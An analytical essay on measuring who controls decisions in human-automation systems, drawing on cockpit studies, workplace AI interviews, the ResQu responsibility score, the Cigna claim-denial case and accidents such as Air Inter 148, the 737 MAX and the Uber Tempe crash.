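Hutchins set out to explain how speeds are remembered, rather than how people decide what to do about them. His account still shows a good deal about who decides, because he follows each number from one place to the next. The speeds come from a printed booklet that the crew cannot alter. The crew select the page and choose between two flap settings for the landing. Instructions from air traffic control help determine how fast the aircraft flies at each point. The flying pilot decides when to call for more flap, and the other pilot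 can object before moving the handle.

Hutchins points out that the posted card preserves both the speeds and an earlier decision about the landing. Suppose the pilot choosing the card turns to the page for 112,000 pounds by mistake. Both pilots then set their markers too low. The landing checklist has them compare the markers with each other and with the card, and everything agrees. To find the error, someone has to compare the weight on the card with the weight display a few inches above it. The comparison is easy, and several moments in the approach might prompt it, but Hutchins doubts anyone can predict how many such extra checks a crew will make. If nobody makes this one, the flying pilot still calls for every flap setting, but at speeds determined by the other pilot's mistake.

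Hutchins's account, which he calls "somewhat stylized", is limited as evidence about control. He takes the procedures from an airline's manual and uses his observations to explain them, so the actions belong to roles rather than to two particular people on a particular flight. The account shows that the second pilot has an opportunity to question a call for flaps, but not how often second pilots do this or who prevails when they disagree. Another paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that Hutchins's description and a later one by Henriqson and colleagues improved on studies of individual pilots but still fall short of describing the cockpit as a joint system.

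### AI that recommends, decides or directs

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) looked at more recent workplace systems. The researchers interviewed 16 people in the United States who used AI in their daily work (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management). Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers found the AI in three roles, which they call assistant, arbiter and manager.

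In healthcare the AI was an assistant. It suggested diagnoses or marked possible abnormalities on a scan, and the clinician decided what to do. One radiologist said, "We make the final call."

In finance, the AI was an arbiter. Automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff told the customers. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. Some staff described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed important context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result.

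In management, the AI's output became the default. Some systems assigned shifts or tasks, while others made recommendations to professionals. A recruiting director said of the second kind, "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point." The team usually followed it, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the others.

The recruiting director and the radiologist might have the same entries in a decision table, because in both cases the AI proposes and a person selects. Lee and colleagues distinguish them by asking what happens when someone departs from the AI's output. For the radiologist, evaluating and overriding the output is an ordinary part of the job. In the recruiting team, people have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting it, so a recruiter who is unsure about a candidate has a reason to let the recommendation stand. How hard it is to reject the AI's output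 is therefore worth recording beside the name of whoever has the final say.

Lee and colleagues call the wider problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers still have to answer for results after authority over those results has moved to the AI. It closely resembles the double bind that Woods described in 1985, but the bank staff were in some ways worse off, because Woods's user could at least reject the machine's solution. A banker who can only pass on a refusal has no control over that decision, even though the customer will naturally complain to the banker.

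The interviews also suggest that a system can direct people less than its owners believe. One crew member at a multinational chain said somebody came in to check whether staff were following the AI's assignments. Staff followed the assignments for a while, then went back to working as they preferred. A researcher who visited only around the time of a check would conclude that the AI ran the shift. This is a good reason to follow Woods's advice to stay until people stop adjusting their behaviour.

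Lee and colleagues report mostly what workers said about their work, and demonstrations tend to show typical cases. The radiologist's remark about the final call establishes who has formal authority, but not whether radiologists look at the scan before they see the AI's marks, or how often they change their minds afterwards. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave the final answer, yet their estimates still moved towards the AI's. Each of the three AI roles also came from a single sector, because Lee and colleagues chose sectors that contrasted. With five or six people in each, it is hard to tell whether bankers and recruiters differed because of the AI's role or because their jobs are different.

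### Two sessions with the same result

The housing office illustrates the difference between reporting a result and following a case. Suppose two clerks handle similar applications. Both families earn slightly too much to qualify, both sent a payslip that somebody filed under the wrong name, and both receive a refusal.

| Step | First clerk | Second clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Program asks for the rent; clerk types it in | Program asks for the rent; clerk types it in |
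| Proposing | Program recommends refusal because the payslip is missing | Program recommends refusal because the payslip is missing |
| Redirecting | Nobody | Clerk searches for the payslip, finds it and checks the income |
| Reason the clerk accepts | Missing payslip | Income above the limit |
| Result | Refusal | Refusal |

A report on the joint performance of clerk and program would record two correct refusals. Someone who had watched the clerks work would know that the first would have sent the same letter whatever income the payslip showed, while the second took over the enquiry and would probably have paid the family if the payslip had shown a lower income.

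Hutchins and Roth's team both worked within the one-system tradition. Their studies show who or what directed the work because they followed the steps inside the system instead of reporting only how well it performed. Readers also need to see enough of those steps to disagree with the researcher about them. In his chapter for Klein and colleagues, Woods complained that field studies tend to leap from the data to the conclusions, so readers can accept or reject an interpretation but cannot rework it. Researchers rarely published all their protocols, the step-by-step records of each session, though Woods named Roth's team as an exception.

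## Measure how much the human changes the outcome

A researcher who watches two clerks at work can learn that one would have paid the family if the evidence had been different and the other would not. An office that sends out thousands of letters a month also needs to know how often such differences matter, which requires counting across many decisions. The obvious counts, such as how often the clerk overrides the program, are harder to interpret than they look.

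### A score for the human's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a single number to measure what they call causal responsibility, the share of an outcome that is due to a person's own contribution, as distinct from blame or duty. The number depends on how well an observer who knew only the machine's output could predict what the human would do. If the observer could predict it perfectly, the human added nothing, and if the machine's output didn't help at all, the choice was entirely the human's.

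The calculation needs a measure of unpredictability, and Douer and Meyer use *entropy*, which comes from information theory. For a choice *X* whose options have probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If a clerk pays half of all families and refuses the other half, an observer can predict her next decision no better than chance, and *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. If she pays nine families in ten, guessing "pay" is usually right, and *H*(*X*) drops to 0.47 bits. If she pays every family, *H*(*X*) is 0 bits.

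Now let *Y* be the program's recommendation. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the unpredictability that remains, on average, once the observer knows *Y*. To find it, the analyst works out the entropy of the clerk's choices separately for the files the program would pay and the files it would refuse. She then averages the two, giving more weight to the commoner kind. The human's share is

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

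and runs from 0 to 1.

The score distinguishes the two imaginary housing offices described earlier. In both, the clerk and program together were right 92 per cent of the time, but one clerk approved every recommendation and the other changed 16 in every hundred. Suppose that both programs recommend payment and refusal equally often. The first clerk scores 0. If the second rejects both kinds of recommendation at the same rate, *H*(*X*) is 1 bit, *H*(*X*|*Y*) is 0.63 bits, and she scores 0.63. Entropy rises steeply at first, so even a few departures that an observer cannot foresee produce a fairly high score, and 0.63 does not mean that she decides 63 per cent of the cases.

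Douer and Meyer analysed an example in which a weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a human with separate evidence makes the final choice. They assumed that the human is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. Such a person should follow a better machine more often, so the human's share falls as the machine improves. In their example, the share drops below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from non-targets.

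The human's share can stay higher if the human and the designers disagree about which errors are worse. With a machine three times as good as the human, the share was under 10 per cent when the human and the designers agreed, but 40 to 50 per cent when their thresholds for acting differed by a factor of more than ten. In the housing office, a clerk who thinks refusing a needy family is far worse than overpaying one has reason to overrule even a very accurate program if its designers weighed the two errors equally.

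### The alarm in the dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the score to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that sends an alert when the milk runs out. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and sends an alert while the container still holds milk. If the operator flushes the container, the detergent ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. If he suspects a false alert, he can leave the control room, climb a ladder and look inside. This takes about 15 minutes, and if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

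The alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell whether a container was empty 90 per cent of the time, by remembering when they last filled it. For every million alerts, the numbers come out as follows:

| | Operator thinks it is empty | Operator thinks it holds milk |
|---|---|---|
| Container is empty | 899,775 | 99,975 |
| Container holds milk | 25 | 225 |

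The operator doubts 100,200 of these alerts, and only 225 of the ones he doubts are false. Checking every doubtful alert would waste 750 shekels on each of the 99,975 true ones, or about 75 million shekels. Obeying them all would lose 5,040 shekels on each of the 225 false ones, or about 1.1 million. His best policy is therefore to obey every alert, including those he believes to be wrong. What he does then depends entirely on the alert, so *H*(*X*|*Y*) is zero and so is his share. (Readers who look up the formula should know that *H*(*X*|*Y*) equals *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*), where *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the two together. The dairy paper subtracts *H*(*X*) instead, which is a misprint.)

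How bad would the sensors have to be before the operator's doubts were worth acting on? If a fraction *f* of alerts is false, he should check a doubtful alert when

0.9*f* × 5,040 > 0.1(1 − *f*) × 750

The left side is the expected loss from obeying when he has doubts, and the right side is the expected loss from checking. The condition holds once *f* exceeds about 1.6 per cent, roughly 65 times the actual rate of 0.025 per cent.

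Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five employees and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning. The shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier but was out of the room, and the factory lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. Of the five employees, the control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave ratings similar to the supervisor's.

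In another incident, the operator doubted an alert, checked it and found it was right. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker held him responsible for that loss too. Apparently, the same people may blame an operator in this factory whether he obeys an alert or checks it, much as in Woods's double bind. Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal, which seems right because they come from only five people.

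The supervisor said that the operator could have called him back and asked, but the calculation leaves this option out. It includes only flushing the container and climbing the ladder. When the operator doubts an alert, obeying it carries an expected loss of about 11 shekels (225 in 100,200, times 5,040). Any check that costs less and settles the question is worth making. Delay costs the factory 50 shekels a minute, so the check can take up to about 14 seconds, which might be long enough to ask a question over a radio. The operator's share is zero partly because nobody gave him a quick way to ask the person who knew.

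### What the score leaves out

A score of zero describes what the operator does under the best policy, not what he is able to do. The system flushes nothing until he presses the button, and he can go and look first. Strictly speaking, he has some control over the decision, though he has good reasons not to use it. The score measures effective influence, so an investigator still has to find out separately whether the person could have acted otherwise in the time available.

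The score also counts random departures as a human contribution. Suppose that a reviewer sees two recommendations equally often and departs from 5 per cent of them at random, because she is tired and clicks the wrong button. *H*(*X*) is 1 bit, and

*H*(*X*|*Y*) = 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 ≈ 0.29

so she scores 0.29. A second reviewer who departs from 5 per cent of each recommendation, and picks exactly the wrong ones, also scores 0.29. If the program is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the second reviewer raises accuracy to 100 per cent and the first lowers it to 90.5. Douer and Meyer's model assumes no noise inside the system, so it credits the human with everything that the machine's output does not explain. The score needs a companion record of why the person departed and whether she was right.

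A different problem arises when the machine makes the same proposal every time. Suppose the housing program drafts letters, and the clerk approves nine in ten and refuses the rest. The program's output is always "send this letter", so *Y* never varies and does not help predict her decision. *H*(*X*|*Y*) then equals *H*(*X*), and the clerk scores 1 even though the program wrote every word. Approval prompts for AI agents often work this way.

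Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often operates before any final decision, when a system determines which options people will encounter. The analyst can include some of this in the calculation by letting *Y* be the particular draft and the outcome be the letter that goes out, if any. If the program has 1,024 equally likely drafts, the choice among them accounts for 10 bits whenever a letter goes out, while the clerk's approval or refusal adds only 0.47 bits, so her share falls from 1 to about 0.05.

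Both figures are valid. The first is about whether a letter goes out and the second is about what the family receives, so anyone who reports a score should state which decision it covers.

Douer and Meyer themselves point out that a human who must authorise each action can get the same score as one who can only abort it. The score also doesn't account for time, which matters a great deal in military targeting. The analyst must assume that behaviour stays stable during data collection, so if a clerk is gradually learning to trust the program, the office would have to measure her share repeatedly.

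### Override rates and seconds per decision

Most organisations will never calculate an entropy, but they do keep logs. A common measure they can take from these is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that the human rejects. The agreement rate is the share that the human accepts. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses the agreement rate to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

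Agreement is a poor measure of that tendency, because people should agree with a correct recommendation. The dairy operator does best by agreeing every time. An office would see a low override rate if the program were good, the clerk were inattentive, or both. If managers treated the rate as a target, a clerk could meet it by rejecting files at random.

The override rate is much more useful when the office splits it into how often the clerk rejects wrong recommendations and how often she rejects right ones. If the two rates are the same, her overrides are no better than chance. These rates are harder to measure because someone has to establish the right answers independently for at least a sample of the files.

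Review time can be measured without knowing the right answers, which may be why it attracts attention. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that, according to company documents, doctors at the US health insurer denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at that pace. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor said.

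Cigna disputes this account. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that the process, known as PxDx, "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". The company added that the review happens only after treatment and so does not deny patients care.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Its insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and the company argued that its doctors met this requirement. The judge rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could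 not even oversee the algorithm.

The judge had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling does not establish that the doctors worked at this speed. He let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty proceed but found that the plaintiffs had not pleaded enough to claim the unpaid benefits. He also found that PxDx had not handled three plaintiffs' insurance claims. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The trial was set for 30 November 2027, and a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

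If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, it is strong evidence that the doctors did not read the files, but it doesn't show who controlled the refusals. The plaintiffs allege that PxDx picked out treatments that did not match preset criteria. Whoever set those criteria may have spent months thinking about them, and the average time per claim would not include that work.

Longer reviews are also weak evidence that someone is exercising judgement. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors. People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, and they averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong. Slower participants did better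 once the analysis allowed for other differences between people, so time has some value as a measure, but an office could not tell from the length of a review whether the reviewer had caught the error.

### Planted errors and first judgements

A researcher who plants errors, as Beck and colleagues did, knows the right answers from the start. The share that people correct depends heavily on the kind of error. Participants corrected 82 per cent of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31 per cent of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure. An office that tested its clerks only with typing mistakes would badly overestimate how well they catch a misapplied rule.

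A small change to the task affected how often people intervened, too. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and they made fewer corrections, both of wrong figures and of right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent for the others, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have missed that they were intervening less. A bonus for the best performers made no consistent difference. People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable.

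Wrong suggestions from an AI can also sway professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, 12 of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. The radiologists had formal authority over every rating, but the suggestion had a large effect on what they decided. Almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, compared with the dairy's one false alert in 4,000. Radiologists might be even less watchful if errors were that rare.

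The housing office could run a similar test. It could measure the program's influence by reversing its recommendation on a sample of files and counting how often the clerk's decision reverses too. It could measure the clerks' influence by giving several clerks the same files and recommendations and counting how often they disagree. The office would have to hold back the letters until the test was over, and clerks who knew about the test would probably read more carefully than usual.

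A gentler method is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, as already suggested for the housing office clerks. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experts made 560 assessments this way. An assessment was correct if it put the share of tumour cells on the right side of 25 per cent. The experts switched to the AI's side of that line 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The AI therefore changed about 12 per cent of the assessments and left the group with nine fewer correct ones. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

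*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same approach to compare cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. It recorded automation bias when participants switched from their first answer to follow incorrect advice. The rates were 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other.

This method mainly detects what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice. It is less suited to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, if a program doesn't mention that a family qualifies for a second benefit, the clerk might never notice, and a record of when the clerk changed their mind would not show the omission.

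Asking clerks for a first judgement also changes how they work. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. If the housing office measured its clerks this way for a month and then went back to showing the recommendation first, the program would probably influence them more than the office had measured. The office could avoid this by making the first judgement a permanent step, but that would take up some of the time the program was meant to save.

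### Whether the pair beats the AI alone

Most experiments on humans and AI measure how well the pair performs. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 of them in a meta-analysis, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Pairing improved on the better of the two when that was the human (*g* = 0.46) but did worse when it was the AI (*g* = −0.54).

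Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI, so the results might be outdated. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As before, human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35).

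The second result rests on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Results also varied widely between experiments, and leaving out the outliers reduced the shortfall to −0.20. We can reasonably expect that a human working with a stronger AI will often make its results worse, but the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

A pair's accuracy also doesn't show who made the decisions. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the 2024 analysis in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, the human alone 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. Suppose the task had two possible answers and the human either accepted or reversed the AI's. One person could have reached 69 per cent by reversing only four answers in every hundred, all of them right. Another could have reached it by reversing 31, correcting half of the AI's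 27 wrong answers but spoiling 17 or 18 of its right ones.

If the human had accepted everything, the pair would have scored 73 per cent, the same as the AI, so if the pair scored lower, the human must have changed some outcomes. An office that judges its clerks only by the pair's accuracy may therefore end up rewarding those who approve everything.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that this does not establish cause. Dividing a task this way makes influence harder to measure. Suppose a clerk interviews the family and enters what she learns, and the program then decides the application. Her interview may determine whether the family gets the money, even though she never overrides the program. An analyst who looked only at the program's recommendation and the final letter would give her a ResQu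 score of zero, because her contribution was already in the recommendation.

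## Check who has control when the automation surprises people

Counting a clerk's overrides is useful only if she sometimes disagrees with the program's output, and in much automated work people rarely do. While an autopilot descends at the rate the captain wants, the flight recorder records the same data whether or not the captain could have stopped the descent. Whether the person has control becomes visible when the machine does something the person does not want.

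An *automation surprise* happens when automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot immediately explain. The most detailed records of these events come from accident investigations. These records are a skewed sample because investigators rarely write long reports about crews that recovered in time. They show fairly well what people could do in the last minutes before a crash, but not who makes the decisions on an ordinary day.

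### How a surprise unfolds

David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied these events in airline cockpits during the 1990s. In outline, a typical one goes like this:

1. The automation starts doing something different without a fresh instruction, because it has changed mode or is acting on data the person can't see.
2. The displays give little sign of this, perhaps a few letters on a crowded panel.
3. The person carries on with an outdated picture of what the automation is doing, and may take actions that would be right if the picture were true.
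4. The vehicle behaves oddly, and the person has to work out why before it is too late to correct it.

A *mode* is a state of the automation that determines what the same input will do. Hollnagel and Dekker describe such machines with a rule, δ, that takes the current state and an input and gives an output:

output = δ(state, input)

Someone who is wrong about the machine's state can choose an input carefully and still get the wrong output. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, call this a mode error, where the person does what would suit one mode while the machine is in another. Mode errors are more likely when the machine has many modes, and when outside events can change the mode.

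The last step is a race against time. Let *n* be the time the person needs to notice the problem, *u* the time to understand it, and *a* the time to act and for the vehicle to respond. If *T* is the time left before the outcome is fixed, the person can change it only if

*n* + *u* + *a* < *T*

A captain has the same right to override the autopilot whatever these numbers are, but has control only when the inequality holds.

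Woods and Sarter called the automation behind such events "strong, silent and difficult to direct". Strong automation can carry out long sequences of actions by itself, so it can quickly take a vehicle far from safety, which shortens *T*. Silent automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, which lengthens *n* and *u*. When automation is difficult to direct, the person needs several steps to change its course, which lengthens *a*.

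In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are badly placed to win this race. Hollnagel and Dekker summarise her argument as three ironies. The more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Firms install automation because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

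Long periods in which the automation works well can make this worse. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people learned to hold a model aeroplane steady. After a year or two without practice, they needed about 15 minutes to recover their skill. There is little direct evidence that pilots lose skill because of automation, since the studies are mostly correlational. Drivers can also become less watchful. In another experiment, people whose automation had always worked braked later in an emergency than people whose automation had worked half the time.

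### Air Inter 148: one number, two meanings

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew set the descent by turning a knob, which selected an angle in one mode and a vertical speed in the other. A small window showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

The approach called for an angle of about 3.3 degrees, which at that speed means losing roughly 800 feet a minute. The aircraft descended about four times as fast and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French commission of inquiry thought the crew had probably confused the two modes, but could not rule out other explanations.

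The captain formally had control throughout, while the autopilot flew the aircraft according to the number in the window. The pilots apparently believed they had asked for a normal descent. Their altitude and vertical speed instruments showed otherwise, but they were busy lining up with the runway. The airline had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity alarm.

The crew had about a minute to stop the descent after it began. Either pilot could have done so within seconds, and there was little to understand once somebody looked at the vertical speed. The time to notice, *n*, took up the whole minute. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits.

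### China Airlines 140: the crew against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying the approach to Nagoya when he accidentally pressed the lever for a go-around, the climb a crew makes when it abandons a landing. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which began the go-around. The first officer still meant to land, so he pushed the control wheel forward.

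His push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot tilted the whole tailplane the other way in response. For a while the two largely cancelled out, and the aircraft stayed fairly close to its approach path while becoming badly out of balance. When the autopilot was off and the engines went to high power, the nose rose more than 50 degrees. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

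The captain was in command and the first officer had the controls. The captain knew the aircraft was in go-around mode, and told the first officer that he had triggered it and should disengage it. But neither seems to have realised that the tailplane had moved almost to its limit, and Japan's accident investigation commission found that the aircraft had no warning designed to alert them to this.

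The aircraft crashed about 100 seconds after the lever was pressed, and the captain took over with about 40 seconds left. Early on, the crew could have switched off the autopilot and reset the tailplane. The first officer pushed the wheel, as a pilot naturally does to lower the nose, but in this mode that did not disconnect the autopilot. After earlier incidents, Airbus had recommended but not required a modification that would have let pilots disconnect the autopilot by pushing the wheel in this mode. China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

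The crew and the autopilot were each undoing what the other did. Saying that they lost control of the aircraft together is true, but it omits this.

### The 737 MAX: software the pilots had not heard of

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser (the horizontal part of the tail) if the aircraft seemed to be pitched too high. MCAS was active while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one sensor at a time. According to Hollnagel and Dekker, Boeing wanted the MAX to fly like earlier 737s for certification, and insisted that pilots moving from those models needed no extra training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

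On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. After take-off from Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on his control wheel, but each time MCAS started again a few seconds later. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

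The captain formally had control and was flying by hand, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser. The cockpit was full of warnings, including a shaking control column and messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, but none referred to MCAS. It was easy to notice that something was wrong, so the problem was *u*, the time to understand it.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before, with a third pilot in the cockpit. After several nose-down movements, the crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. They saved the aircraft without knowing what was wrong with it, and reported that a different function, the "speed trim system", was running the wrong way.

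On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. After the first MAX crash, Boeing had sent out a bulletin that described the symptoms and pointed to an existing procedure, and had then told airlines about MCAS. Hollnagel and Dekker's claim that pilots and airlines "were never made aware" of the software is therefore only partly true of this second crash. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power to the stabiliser, but by then they were flying too fast to move it with the hand wheel. The power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

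US House investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic.

### Tempe: a human as the safeguard

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a video of the operator.

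| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classes it as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Changes the class several times, ending with "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but withholds braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow the car | Looking ahead |
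| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not work out where she was going. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

At 44 miles an hour the car covered about 20 metres a second. The hardest braking the software allowed was 7 metres per second squared, so stopping would take

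20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

or about 1.4 seconds' worth of road. When the software predicted the collision, it was already slightly too late to stop. A driver who needed a second and a half to react, and then braked equally hard, would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before impact.

The operator formally had control, and the car would have responded if she had braked. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road, but she had been looking at her phone. She could therefore have changed the outcome until the last few seconds. Uber also relied on her to take over during the second in which the software withheld braking, but she could not do this because the alarm came at the end of that second.

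### Pilot error and the decisions behind it

Studying the person and the machine as a pair revealed causes of these crashes that a verdict of human error would leave out. An investigator could have blamed each crash on somebody who misread a mode, pressed the wrong lever, left a switch alone or looked at a phone. But the causes also included a window that showed two different quantities in nearly the same way and a control wheel that did not disconnect the autopilot. A manufacturer can fix these for every crew, which is a strong practical argument for the one-system description.

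But "the crew and the automation" includes only the parties inside the vehicle. Boeing had decided that one sensor was enough, and Uber had decided to withhold braking for a second. The people on board could not change either decision during the trip.

We can see how far such decisions settled the outcome by changing one party's contribution at a time. The Lion Air aircraft had landed with different pilots the evening before it crashed, so Boeing had not made a crash certain. But Boeing had made the fault hard to understand by leaving MCAS out of the manuals. If it had designed MCAS to compare both of the aircraft's sensors and stay off when they disagreed, as it later did, neither crew would have had to counteract the software.

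In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have changed the outcome, and so would Volvo's automatic braking if Uber had left it on. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigation, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Prosecutors charged only the operator, but the outcome depended on both her and Uber, and showing that one of them could have prevented it does not clear the other of responsibility.

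### The debate over "automation failure"

If the software did what its designers intended, it is not obvious that the automation failed. Skraaning and Jamieson discussed this problem in a 2023 paper that started a debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. They thought some researchers defined failure too narrowly, by counting only breakdowns of the automation itself, and others too broadly, by counting any human misconception about the automation.

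Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, summarises Skraaning and Jamieson's alternative. It separates elementary failures of the automation from breakdowns in its interaction with people, and adds "systemic" failures, in which the automation works as designed but receives bad data from another part of the system. The 737 MAX fits this last category because MCAS responded to a false reading as Boeing had programmed it to. Skraaning and Jamieson left out slips by people and organisations.

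Cooke would include those slips again, because poor design or poor training can cause them. She also suggests predicting how the whole system will respond to a failure, not just how one operator will, because automation is usually used alongside many people and other machines. She describes one method that records who talks to whom during an exercise and looks for sharp changes in the entropy of the pattern, as signs that the system is reorganising.

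One experiment she reports, by Demir and colleagues, shows why the people in the system still need separate attention. Teams flew a simulated drone with a supposedly autonomous teammate that was actually played by a person. When part of a display failed, team members passed each other the missing information. When the supposed AI failed, they could succeed only by repeating their request until it complied, and many gave up and moved to the next target. Some assumed they were at fault because the AI should know better. People who think this way may not overrule a machine even when they have the power to.

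*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) points out that the concept of automation failure has limits as the system's boundaries expand, and argues for accepting several definitions. It also argues that a list of failure types might help testers identify hazards but is unlikely to directly help prevent accidents.

Drawing a wider boundary around the system helps locate control, since an analysis limited to the cockpit would leave out Boeing. But adding Boeing, the regulator and the airline does not show which of them could have changed the outcome, or when. An investigator still has to ask that about each one, whatever the failure is called.

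### Sharing control or trading it

Designers also disagree about whether to hand control back and forth. In *traded* control, the human and the machine do the same task at different times, as in the Uber car. In *shared* control, they do it together. De Winter and colleagues focus on a version of shared control in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel what the automation is doing and push against it. Two of them take opposite sides in the paper.

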